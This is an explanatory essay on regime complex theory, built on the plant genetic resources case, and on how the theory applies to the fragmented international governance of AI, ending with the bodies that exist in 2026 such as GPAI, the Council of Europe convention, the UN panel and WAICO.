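# Regime complex theory and the fragmentation of global AI governance

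## What a regime complex is

A regime complex is a set of partially overlapping international regimes that govern one issue, with no agreed hierarchy among them. A trade treaty, an environmental convention and a United Nations agency may each have rules on the same subject, and no higher authority decides which rule applies when they conflict. Kal Raustiala, a legal scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, and David Victor, then at Stanford, introduced the term in 2004 in a study of who owns plant genes. Other scholars have since applied it to refugees, biodiversity, climate change and, from 2020, artificial intelligence. For AI, the practical question is whether states should build one central institution or work through many.

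The concept of a regime complex builds on that of an international regime. Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, defined a regime as a set of principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, stated or unstated, that leads states and other actors to expect the same conduct of one another on some international issue. In his definition, principles are beliefs about facts, causes and what is right. Norms are standards of behaviour in the form of rights and obligations, rules require or forbid specific actions, and decision-making procedures are the usual ways of making and carrying out collective choices. A one-off bargain is not a regime. In the Korean War, for example, the belligerents observed limits such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries out of short-term calculation, and they changed their behaviour when their calculations changed.

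Krasner also distinguished change within a regime, where states alter rules or procedures, from change of the regime itself, where they abandon its principles or norms. Spies who bug an embassy weaken the regime that protects diplomats, but their secrecy suggests that they still accept its norms. When Iran's government approved the seizure of American diplomats, it challenged the regime outright. Some scholars doubted that regimes mattered. In the same volume as Krasner, Susan Strange argued that regimes collapse as soon as bargaining power or perceived national interest shifts, so they explain little by themselves.

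Later research mostly studied regimes one at a time, typically following a single core agreement and the organisation that ran it. The favourite environmental example was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Raustiala and Victor objected that this method treats regimes as "decomposable", meaning that it assumes a scholar can explain how a regime's rules came about without considering its surroundings. They argued that this assumption became harder to defend as treaties multiplied and reached further into domestic policy.

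They called the separate regimes that make up a regime complex elemental regimes. Each has its own explicit agreement, forum and participants. Their rules affect the same conduct, but an agreement in one forum doesn't automatically extend to the others or clearly override them. International law does contain some claims to hierarchy. Article 103 of the UN Charter puts the Charter above other treaties, while the European Union's Court of Justice puts European law and human rights above conflicting international law. Alter and Raustiala (2018) observe in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* that merely stating such claims together shows how contestable they are.

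### The case of plant genetic resources

Plant genetic resources include seeds, plant extracts and genetic codes. Raustiala and Victor distinguish "raw" resources, such as a rainforest flower with a potentially useful gene, from "worked" ones, such as a seed variety or drug developed from raw ones. For most of history neither kind had an owner. A farmer could own a plant but not its genes, and collectors carried samples freely to places like Kew Gardens outside London. Over the twentieth century governments replaced this open access with ownership piecemeal, through five elemental regimes.

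Commercial seed breeders began asking for legal protection in the 1920s. Industrialised states granted it internationally in 1961 through the International Convention for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants, known by its French initials as UPOV. The convention established "plant breeders' rights", a limited form of intellectual property. Holders could stop competitors from copying a new variety but not from using it to breed another, and raw plant resources stayed free for everyone.

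Developing countries came to resent this arrangement. Many of the valuable samples came from their territory at little or no charge, and they then had to pay for varieties bred partly from those samples. They responded through the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), whose members adopted the International Undertaking on Plant Genetic Resources on 23 November 1983. The text, in FAO's *Resolution 8/83* (1983), invokes a "universally accepted principle" that these resources are a heritage of mankind and should be available without restriction. Eight industrialised countries entered formal reservations, so the principle was not in fact universally accepted. The Undertaking covered bred varieties as well as raw material, so it contradicted the rights that breeders held under UPOV. It was also non-binding, and the industrialised countries went on collecting raw material freely while refusing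 to share their own improved varieties.

In 1989 FAO members tried to reconcile the positions by adding an annex with an "agreed interpretation" general enough to let most of the hesitant countries join, though the United States, Canada and Japan stayed out. Two years later they added another annex that reversed the original idea by making the heritage of mankind "subject to the sovereignty of states over their plant genetic resources". Biotechnology had raised hopes of large revenues from wild plants, and a 1991 contract between the drug company Merck and a Costa Rican conservation institute made those hopes look realistic. Developing countries that had opposed ownership now wanted it for themselves. By Krasner's test this was a change of the regime rather than an adjustment within it, although it was made in an annex to a document whose first article still proclaimed the older principle.

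The 1992 UN Convention on Biological Diversity confirmed national sovereignty over genetic resources in almost the same words. It also obliged each party to take measures to share the benefits of commercial use fairly with the state that had supplied the material. The United States decided not to ratify the convention partly because it opposed that provision.

Meanwhile, almost the same governments were finishing a round of trade talks that produced, in 1994, the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), part of the new World Trade Organization (WTO). Under its Article 27.3(b), members may refuse patents on plants and animals but must protect plant varieties "either by patents or by an effective sui generis system", or by a combination. *Sui generis* here means a system made specially for plants. Some drafters had UPOV in mind, but other states would not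 endorse it, so the phrase stayed vague. According to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO, 2023), India reportedly accepted the wording only after clarifications from two officials, one of them the head of the trade body that preceded the WTO.

These rules conflicted in the world's seed banks. The Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, a network of crop research centres, held large collections under the old open-access principle. After 1992 it tried ignoring the biodiversity convention and splitting its collections into samples from before and after that year, but neither approach worked. A modern crop variety can descend from dozens of strains, and nobody could divide its value among the strains' countries of origin.

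The remedy was a new FAO treaty, the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture. The FAO Conference adopted it on 3 November 2001, by 116 votes to none with Japan and the United States abstaining, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 30 October* (2001), though Raustiala and Victor date it to 2002. It entered into force on 29 June 2004. The treaty created a shared pool of 35 food crops and 29 forages that breeders may draw on. Those who commercialise products from the pool pay part of their profits into a conservation fund. Governments had partly restored, for staple crops, the commons they had spent two decades dismantling.

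The biodiversity convention and the WTO had broadly the same members, but their rules conflicted because governments sent different officials to each. Agriculture ministries ran the FAO talks, environment ministries ran the biodiversity convention, and trade negotiators and intellectual property lawyers concentrated on TRIPS. Plant breeders dominated UPOV. By the 1990s more than a dozen intergovernmental committees were working on the subject, and a solution that suited the officials on one committee often failed to persuade their compatriots on another. Alter and Raustiala argue more generally that two institutions with identical member states can still reach different decisions if one has a staff of economists and regular contact with industry, and the other has an environmental mandate and many civil society groups in attendance.

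Although the forums had equal legal standing, some had more influence than others. TRIPS was backed by the WTO's system for enforcing rulings. Raustiala and Victor judged that the biodiversity convention and the FAO annexes had minimal effect on how genetic resources moved.

### Four conjectures

Raustiala and Victor used this history to explore four conjectures about how rules develop in a regime complex.

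Raustiala and Victor expected old rules to constrain new ones. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol started with no international rules on ozone-depleting chemicals, so they could write precise obligations and timetables that reflected the power and interests of the parties. The TRIPS negotiators had to work between two existing sets of rules, breeders' rights and the 1983 Undertaking, and they fell back on the formula of Article 27.3(b). If Raustiala and Victor are right, this partly answers Strange, because the content of the rules no longer follows directly from the distribution of power. The evidence is mixed, however, because earlier clauses influenced particular later ones, but the basic principle still changed over the century from common heritage to ownership. Raustiala and Victor acknowledge this by limiting the effect to the middle scale, where individual rules shape later rules.

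Forum shopping means taking an issue to the institution most likely to give a favourable result. Developing countries used the FAO, which was open to all states and where they outnumbered developed countries. The United States used trade talks, where it could offer access to its market in exchange for stronger intellectual property rules. When developing countries lost on TRIPS, they pressed the same demands in the biodiversity convention, which was easy to enter and already had a crowded agenda. *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Meunier, 2007) distinguishes this kind of campaign from ordinary forum shopping. A forum shopper wants a favourable decision from one body, while a "regime shifter" builds up statements and rules in parallel bodies to change the global rules as a whole.

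The third conjecture is that legal conflicts concentrate at the "joints" where elemental regimes meet. FAO members dealt quickly with contradictions inside the Undertaking by adding annexes, but dealing with contradictions between the FAO and the biodiversity convention took most of a decade and a new treaty.

Treaties can manage such conflicts with a savings clause, which sets out how a treaty relates to other agreements. These clauses are hard to write, as the talks on the 2001 treaty show. Australia, supported by Argentina, Canada and the United States, wanted a statement that nothing in the treaty would affect parties' rights and obligations under other agreements, which would have shielded TRIPS. Norway and Iran insisted that the treaty must not rank below other agreements. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the compromise went into the preamble, which affirms that the treaty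 implies no change in rights and obligations under other agreements, then adds that this is not intended "to create a hierarchy" between them. The negotiators had in effect written the defining feature of a regime complex, its lack of hierarchy, into the treaty. The preamble therefore gives little guidance on how to resolve an actual conflict between the treaty and TRIPS.

States sometimes deliberately make a rule in one institution that conflicts with a rule in another, in order to force change in the second. Raustiala and Victor call this strategic inconsistency. They read the 1983 Undertaking this way, along with the passages of the biodiversity convention that seem to place intellectual property below environmental and development goals. The tactic relies on diplomats being uncomfortable enough with a glaring contradiction to put it on the agenda. Poor coordination between ministries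 therefore explains only some of the conflicts, since governments created others on purpose. One history is not enough to tell how much each cause contributed.

The remaining conjecture is that when negotiators cannot agree on detail across several forums, they adopt broad rules and let practice settle the meaning after signature. The seed banks fit this well, since years of failed workarounds showed what a workable treaty would have to contain. Article 27.3(b) fits it less well. It provided for a review of national experience, which was to begin in 1999 according to WIPO and in 1998 according to Raustiala and Victor, but the review had barely started by the end of 2003. Alter and Meunier propose that states clarify ambiguous rules when their preferences are similar and block clarification when their preferences diverge, because ambiguity lets each state keep the reading it likes. This would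 explain the difference between the two cases, and it implies that some vague rules may never be clarified.

Raustiala and Victor wrote that they were not attempting a full theory, and that their aim was to show that the concept was useful. They also described the plant case as unusually intricate, so although it is a good place to find these mechanisms, it is a poor basis for estimating how common they are. Their suggestion that regime complexes would spread to areas such as chemicals and energy was a forecast.

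### The continuum and a stricter definition

*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2011) distinguishes regime complexes from other institutional arrangements by placing them on a continuum from full integration to full fragmentation. A fully integrated regime regulates an issue through comprehensive, hierarchical rules. Nested regimes are less integrated, with an identifiable core and a partial hierarchy; a familiar example is a framework convention with subordinate protocols. Regime complexes are more fragmented still, and their elements are linked but have no overall architecture. Fully fragmented institutions have no core and weak or non-existent links. Keohane and Victor classify climate change governance as a regime complex and argue that this arrangement could address the problem better than any comprehensive regime that states would accept.

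Centralisation and fragmentation are more general terms for movement along this continuum. Centralisation is the degree to which one umbrella institution governs an issue. Fragmentation is a patchwork of institutions on one issue that differ in scope, membership and often rules. A regime complex is already fragmented in this broad sense, but it is not at the far end of the continuum. The term is neutral here, since a patchwork may work well or badly.

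The boundaries between the four positions are less firm than they appear on a line. Alter and Meunier count nested, parallel and overlapping regimes as part of "regime complexity". They doubt that nesting changes the politics much, because international law does not by default rank one treaty above another.

In *Regime complexes*, Orsini, Morin and Young (2013) defined a regime complex more tightly, as a network of three or more international regimes on a common subject, with overlapping membership, whose interactions people recognise as potentially problematic, whether or not anyone manages them well. They dropped the requirement that no regime rank above another, calling it ambiguous and unnecessary.

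Orsini and colleagues' definition excludes any pair of regimes, however badly they clash, and any larger group whose rules coexist without anyone seeing a problem. Raustiala and Victor's definition includes both kinds of group but excludes arrangements with a fixed hierarchy, such as a convention and its protocols, which Orsini and colleagues could include if the parts caused friction. By 1994 the plant case meets both definitions. Whether it did in 1983 is less clear, because UPOV and the Undertaking contradicted each other but there was a third regime only if an informal network of seed banks counts as one.

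Alter and Raustiala defended the original criterion. They argue that the number of institutions does not matter as long as more than one can plausibly claim authority over the issue, and that a definition need not require interaction because overlapping authority makes clashes unavoidable. For them, the key feature is the absence of hierarchy, which allows a government that loses in one forum to try again in another. This is persuasive, since forum shopping and strategic inconsistency would achieve much less if some body could rule on which agreement prevailed. The broader definition is also better for comparing centralised with fragmented governance. Requiring potentially problematic interactions would exclude cases in which many institutions coexist without trouble, making regime complexes look worse than they are.

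## One central AI institution or many: the 2020 analysis

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp (2020) used the theory of regime complexes to examine whether international governance of AI could stay fragmented or needed a central organisation. Cihon worked on AI governance at Oxford, Maas on law at Copenhagen and Kemp on existential risk at Cambridge. They presented the paper at a conference on AI and ethics in February 2020 and published a journal version, *Fragmentation and the Future*, that December. The journal version extends the analysis to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), their term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

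Governments were already facing the choice. Canada and France had proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, the United States had vetoed it at the G7 in 2019, and talks on a replacement had moved to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. UN agencies for labour, telecommunications and civil aviation had started work on AI, though states had not created them for that purpose and many could not enforce rules effectively. In 2019 all three authors had signed a submission that called for specialised central agencies to coordinate AI policy. In 2020 they were more cautious, describing themselves as agnostic about how states should centralise and weighing the advantages and disadvantages in the abstract.

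Cihon and colleagues treated centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is highly but not entirely centralised under the WTO, while environmental agreements are much less centralised. A central AI body could likewise cover only part of the field, either a few linked, high-risk subjects such as autonomous weapons and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or inputs such as computing hardware. Some critics argued that AI is too varied a set of technologies to regulate as one subject. Cihon and colleagues replied that "environment" and "energy" are also hard to define, yet governments run ministries for both.

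The 2020 analysis used Orsini and colleagues' stricter definition of a regime complex. This choice made little difference to the comparison, because the analysis also considered institutions that support one another.

The 2020 analysis draws lessons from the history of trade, environmental and security regimes and groups them under six considerations. In its assessment, political power and efficient participation favour centralisation, while slowness and brittleness, and the trade-off between breadth and depth, count against it. Forum shopping and policy coordination could point either way, depending on how states design the central body.

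### Power and participation

Centralisation concentrates authority over rules and knowledge in fewer institutions, and Cihon and colleagues expected such institutions to have more influence over states and rival organisations. Their main example is the WTO. Its most-favoured-nation principle, under which a member must treat all other members equally, became a foundation of world trade. The WTO's influence also spread well beyond trade. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules, which is known as the chilling effect.

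The chilling effect is good evidence of an institution's power, but it may not show a benefit, because environmental negotiators gave up a tool they might have wanted. A strong AI body with a narrow mandate could similarly discourage other institutions from making rules on, say, privacy or labour.

Cihon and colleagues used hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to show the problems caused by the lack of a central authority. HFCs are potent greenhouse gases, but the Montreal Protocol had encouraged their use since 1987 as a replacement for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Nobody had the authority to settle this contradiction, because when environmental treaties overlap or conflict, their members have no duty to defer to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Cihon and colleagues date the remedy, the Kigali Amendment, to 2015, but according to UNEP's *Kigali Story*, the parties adopted it on 15 October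 2016 and it entered into force on 1 January 2019. It commits all countries to cut HFCs by more than 80 per cent over 30 years.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol ended the conflict by amending their own treaty, and this matters more than the corrected date. On these dates the conflict lasted 29 years, which supports the complaint that regime complexes correct themselves slowly. But the amendment shows that they can do so without a central authority.

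Cihon and colleagues later qualified their argument that a central institution would have more political power. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO all had the express support of the United States, so their strength may simply reflect American power. States with a technological lead had broadly opposed both a ban on autonomous weapons and a convention on cyberwarfare, and a new organisation would not change their interests. Susan Strange raised a similar doubt about regimes in general. If that doubt is right, a campaign for a central AI body could use up scarce political attention on a problem that is really geopolitical.

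The argument from participation depends less on great-power politics. Hundreds of environmental agreements are in force, so governments pay to attend separate meetings, report to separate bodies and fund secretariats that duplicate one another's work. States with few resources find it hardest to keep up. Cihon and colleagues saw the same strain in AI, where civil society groups faced simultaneous meetings around the world and international organisations each had to hire scarce machine learning experts. They did not quantify this strain.

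They also feared that companies would gain influence wherever their critics could not afford to attend. It is uncertain whether centralisation would help. A single forum is cheaper both for a small charity to attend and for a company to lobby. With many forums, a company has more bodies to win over, but it can afford to send people to all of them.

### Speed, brittleness and depth

Central institutions take a long time to build. Negotiators spent three years on the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which took another eight years to enter into force. Cihon and colleagues also compared two rounds of talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree a 26 per cent tariff cut. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree a 38 per cent cut. Cihon and colleagues expected AI talks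 to be slow as well, because a few states have far larger stakes in the technology than the rest and companies know more about it than governments do. During the talks, the leading developers could set the rules in practice.

The WTO's table of trade rounds gives slightly different numbers, 23 countries in 1947 and 123 in the Uruguay Round. A bigger problem is the difference in scope. The 1947 round dealt only with tariffs, while the Uruguay Round also covered services, intellectual property and dispute settlement, and created the WTO, so its length reflects a larger agenda as well as a larger membership. Martin (2007), whose article *Why is it so difficult?* was the source of Cihon and colleagues' figures, judged that the trade system had managed its growing membership reasonably well. VoxEU, an economics website, lists the number of participants as one of several possible causes of ever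 longer rounds and calls the causes "far from obvious".

*Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Maas, 2024), a later set of slides, gives a more convincing precedent from nuclear governance. States founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. The agency took about a decade to assume a leading role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and gained much stronger verification powers only in 1997, so there were long delays even after it was founded.

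Cihon and colleagues used "brittleness" to mean that a central institution may fail to adapt, or may fall under the control of the interests it is supposed to regulate. They cited accusations that companies had undue influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and the International Labour Organization's difficulty reforming itself in the 1990s. The public failure of a flagship AI institution could also discredit better proposals that followed. They argued that a regime complex fails in this way only if all its parts break or stop innovating at once.

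That last claim is too generous to regime complexes, because every institution in one can do its job well while an important problem falls outside all their mandates. Cihon and colleagues wrote that international law did not clearly cover AI-enabled cyberwarfare or high-level machine intelligence. They also conceded that brittleness is not inherent in centralisation, since regular renegotiation, expiry dates and rules written as general principles can all keep an institution adaptable. Yet they listed slowness and brittleness together as a point against centralisation. By their own reasoning, only slowness clearly counts against it, and brittleness belongs with the considerations that depend on design.

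The other point against centralisation is the trade-off between breadth (many participants) and depth (strict commitments). A central body needs wide membership to coordinate policy, but strict rules deter states from joining. The example is the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, whose negotiators expected the US Senate to reject a binding treaty. They chose a system of national pledges and reviews with few legal obligations, which the president could accept alone. This weakened every party's obligations, and the United States left anyway. The problem could be acute for AI because the states leading its development include some of those most averse to international rules.

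Separate agreements might let such states accept some rules without the whole package. Cihon and colleagues mention a proposal to divide the governance of autonomous weapons into treaties on testing, liability and limits to use. Their precedent is the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate. According to its defenders, it bypassed deadlock in the UN climate talks and won commitments from states that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. Those commitments were voluntary, so fragmentation in this case brought in more participants but not stricter rules, and the Paris Agreement achieved much the same under a central framework. Cihon and colleagues also observe that successful regimes, such as those for trade and ozone, tend to gain both members and stricter commitments over time, so the trade-off may be less severe over several decades than when an agreement is signed.

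### Forum shopping and coordination

Cihon and colleagues illustrated forum shopping with the history of intellectual property in trade, a broader case than the earlier example of plant genetic resources. Developed states resisted efforts to address intellectual property in the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD). They pushed it towards WIPO and then into the WTO, over the protests of developing states. Cihon and colleagues noted that the United States has led most successful moves of this kind.

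Their counterexample is the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines. Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons were slow, so campaigners and sympathetic states concluded a ban elsewhere. By 2020 campaigners against autonomous weapons were threatening to do the same. Cihon and colleagues thought this could speed up progress, but could also lead to more forum shopping and agreements that nobody carries out. Their discussion of breadth and depth suggests why, since it includes landmines among the subjects on which the leading AI states had resisted international rules. A new forum can produce a ban quickly because reluctant states stay away, but their conduct may matter most.

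A central body might prevent evasive forum shopping, but it could also block the kind that produced the landmine ban. Companies choose between forums too. Leading AI firms had sent representatives to the OECD's expert group on AI but did not appear to give the same priority to UN efforts such as the Internet Governance Forum. Cihon and colleagues therefore left open whether forum shopping would help or harm AI governance overall.

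The 2020 analysis also reached no firm conclusion about coordination. A central body can reduce conflicts between mandates and give states a common point of reference, as the WTO has done in trade. But separate institutions can also adjust to one another. For example, several organisations have worked to cut greenhouse gas emissions within their own fields, often at the request of the parties to the UN climate convention. Supporters of "polycentric" governance, in which many centres of authority act at different levels, argue that it lets governments test different policies and learn from the results.

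The main historical evidence again comes from trade. The GATT and many regional, bilateral and sectoral treaties gradually came together in the WTO, which suggests that fragmented institutions can organise themselves. The process took decades, and forum shopping and inaction prevailed for many of those years. AI policymakers may not have that long. Rules on computing power or data would affect almost every use of AI, so institutions that regulate separate uses would have to coordinate early. Because a few suppliers control most of the computing power and expertise, Cihon and colleagues doubted that free competition among institutions would work well.

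### High-level machine intelligence

In the journal article, Cihon and colleagues applied these trade-offs to the possible development of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They made the same two recommendations as for AI in general and did not conclude that a single institution must be best even for HLMI.

In their conference paper, Cihon and colleagues suggested that forum shopping could delay or weaken rules on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at a time when speed matters, and that an institution with real authority could act on forecasts of new capabilities instead of waiting for harm. Both points favour a central body. But they also warned that HLMI could change the risks so quickly that an older institution's mandate would no longer cover them. Governments that wanted a body for HLMI would have to write its mandate before they knew what the technology would be like, or wait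 and risk having too little time to set the body up. HLMI therefore strengthens the arguments both for and against a central body, and makes it more important that such a body can change its own rules.

### Design and monitoring

In their first recommendation, on design, Cihon and colleagues thought that a well-designed central regime for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a poor one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation" because early choices persist. The Kyoto Protocol took its model of targets and timetables from the Montreal Protocol, which had taken it from an earlier convention on air pollution, and most countries still frame their Paris Agreement pledges in the same way. A weak central body might likewise survive for decades and impede better ones. Maas later cited research finding that states tend to model new organisations on those they already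 belong to, because copying takes fewer resources and reduces uncertainty. A new AI body could therefore inherit a structure suited to a different problem.

This recommendation rests on an incomplete comparison between structures. It compares a badly designed central body with fragmentation in general, when it should compare the worst central body with the worst regime complex. The argument also needs the premise that a bad central institution is harder to replace than a bad regime complex. That is plausible but not certain, because Raustiala and Victor expected old rules to constrain new ones in regime complexes as well, and the plant treaties took decades to reconcile.

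The second recommendation is to watch the existing institutions, since Cihon and colleagues expected fragmentation to persist for the time being. They proposed three questions, under the headings conflict, coordination and catalyst:

- **Conflict:** how far do the principles and rules of different institutions contradict one another over time?
- **Coordination:** are the institutions taking steps to complement each other, for example through joint projects or rules that reinforce one another?
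- **Catalyst:** is the regime complex organising itself to fill gaps in governance before anyone forces it to?

To answer these questions, researchers could survey experts and officials, map the links between institutions, and use text-analysis software to look for contradictions between their documents. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory or the UN body that coordinates the heads of UN agencies could review the results regularly. These reviews would inform a democratic decision on whether to centralise further.

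Later writers sometimes simplify the analysis. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a study of a Chinese proposal for a new body, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) summarise it as finding that fragmentation has costs but also benefits, because competing forums can experiment and adapt. This summary is accurate but omits that Cihon and colleagues treated the benefits as something to check. They wrote that it was unclear whether the institutions dealing with AI would organise themselves or collide.

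### How much the precedents can settle

Cihon and colleagues do not explain in the conference paper how they chose their precedents, most of which come from trade or the environment. The trade system alone appears under four of the six considerations, where it illustrates the power of a central body, the slowness of large negotiations, forum shopping by strong states and the gradual convergence of separate treaties. A different choice of cases might have produced a different balance. Trade and environmental treaties also mostly concern activities that governments already understood fairly well, whereas companies hold much of the expertise on AI. The precedents can show that each mechanism exists, but not how often it operates or how strongly it would operate in AI.

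Cihon and colleagues also did not weigh the six considerations against each other. Two were in favour of centralisation, two against and two undecided, but that count does not show that the case is evenly balanced, because some considerations may matter more than others. A government that expects dangerous systems within a few years may care most about slowness, while one that fears exclusion from rule-making may put participation costs first. The two could agree on every historical fact and still reach opposite conclusions. Cihon and colleagues did present the work as a foundation for judging specific proposals, and said that the advantages of centralisation would vary with the design.

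A more serious problem is that Cihon and colleagues did not specify how much conflict, or how long a gap, should lead governments to centralise, although their second recommendation depends on such a threshold. Supporters of the existing institutions can therefore read any conflict as a stage on the way to self-organisation, as it was in trade, while critics can read the same conflict as failure. The problem is worse if a central institution takes a decade to negotiate and bring into force, because governments would have to start about a decade before they needed it, when monitoring might still show little wrong.

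In his 2024 slides, Maas used the Collingridge dilemma to explain the problem of timing. Early in a technology's life, regulators lack information about its effects, and by the time they have it, the technology is too entrenched to control easily. He concluded that the initial structure of AI governance may be critical, since governments cannot always amend it later. This argument supports deciding early but does not show which structure to choose.

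### Maas's later position

Maas developed the theory further in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Oxford University Press, 2025), which is free to read online. The book is a rewritten version of his dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, which he submitted in September 2020, between his two papers with Cihon and Kemp. According to the abstract in *OUP Book*, an announcement by the legal research institute LawAI, the book covers changes in how people use AI, in international law as AI affects it, and in the politics of the AI regime complex. Maas argues that many approaches to governance will prove too static unless they adapt to all three.

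Maas takes a clearer side on the choice between one institution and many than he did in 2020. Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, reports that Maas regards a dense, polycentric set of institutions as the most realistic prospect, because AI arrives in a world that already has regimes for trade, security, human rights and many other areas. He also defends this plurality as more flexible and therefore better able to keep up with the technology. He proposes that analysts take five steps instead of searching for the best single institution: examine the origins and political viability of a new regime, map the institutions around it, track whether they are fragmenting or integrating, assess how this affects effectiveness and legitimacy, and then design ways to make the whole system more coherent and resilient.

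The claim that plurality is realistic fits the 2020 forecast that fragmentation would persist, but the claim that it is preferable goes beyond that analysis, in which Cihon and colleagues left open how adaptable fragmented institutions would be. Rayón-Viña finds the book less detailed on political conflict, including who gains and loses from each reform and why those who benefit from opacity would accept limits. That gap matters to the case for plurality because powerful states and companies are best placed to exploit a choice of forums.

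Maas prefers many institutions but is open to a strong one among them. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, he argues that a regime can be effective without being a centralised, worldwide and comprehensive treaty. Yet in 2024, after repeating the 2020 table of considerations, he sketched a binding treaty under a main international organisation with powers to monitor and enforce. All major states able to produce advanced AI would sign it. Members would vote by majority instead of consensus and could amend the treaty easily, and the organisation would coordinate its rules with those of regimes for data, security and trade. He still noted in his closing summary that considerations about centralisation "can cut both ways".

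The 2024 design lies between a fully integrated regime and a loose regime complex on Keohane and Victor's continuum. Its provisions for flexible voting and amendment address some of the 2020 worries about brittleness. The trade-off between breadth and depth remains, because the plan requires the most powerful AI states to accept strict obligations, and Maas allowed two to five years for the negotiations.

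## AI's international institutions in 2026

No international organisation has general authority over AI. Instead, there are many separate bodies, which the political scientists Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg mapped in *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence* (2025). According to Guey and colleagues, who built on that work, Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg coded more than a hundred institutions and found no hierarchy among them, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour. The mapping grew out of a research agenda in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), where Tallberg, Erman and colleagues observed that scholars paid more attention to particular uses of AI than to the overall structure of its global regulation.

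In a related conference paper, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, Geith tracked the field's scale, diversity, density and hierarchy from 2015 to 2024. Raustiala and Victor had defined a regime complex partly by its lack of hierarchy. Geith instead measures hierarchy, so its absence in AI is an empirical finding and could change.

The weak division of labour among AI institutions may matter more than their number. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Westerwinter (2022), whose framework uses the same dimensions, identify hierarchy, task differentiation and management as the main ways relations among institutions working on the same issue are ordered. If the mapping is right, AI has no hierarchy and little task differentiation, so most of the order has to come from management, meaning deliberate coordination among the institutions.

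Many AI institutions rest on voluntary declarations, which may not count as elemental regimes. Raustiala and Victor looked for an explicit agreement, a forum and participants. They didn't require legal force, and they included the FAO's 1983 Undertaking, which was non-binding. The OECD's AI principles qualify by that standard, since governments meet regularly in OECD committees to apply and revise them. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments adopted at a British summit on AI safety in 2023, is a borderline case because it has signatories and had a follow-up summit in Seoul, but has no settled procedure for making further rules. A single statement by the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, looks more like the one-off bargain that Krasner excluded. AI therefore probably has far fewer than a hundred elemental regimes, but still enough overlapping ones to form a regime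 complex.

### The main bodies

The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019, and G20 leaders soon committed to principles drawn from them. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) followed in June 2020. It grew out of the Canadian and French proposal for an international panel, and its founders tied it to human rights and shared democratic values. In 2024 GPAI merged with the OECD's AI programme, and the combined partnership had 44 members at the time.

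The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a binding treaty, the *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. In the preamble, the parties recognise the value of extending their cooperation to other states that share their values. The convention applies fully to public authorities, but each party may choose how to deal with private companies. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, to enter into force.

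The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026 over American objections. The panel assesses evidence but cannot make rules. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting for governments and other groups. The Assembly scheduled meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

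The newest arrangement is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries signed it, among them France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. As The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without a continuing forum or a way to make further decisions, the Paris Call would not yet be an elemental regime.

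### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone further than the signatories of the Paris Call by founding an organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, and governments signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

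The ministry said there were 29 founding signatories, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, which draws on Reuters, also names Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. Ten of the founders are African and twelve are Asian, according to MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Oman also joined (Ameerudheen, 2026, *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body*).

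Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November the Chinese government counted 38 founding members. The original 29, these eight and China add up to 38 if the 29 did not include China, though most news reports gave 29 as the total.

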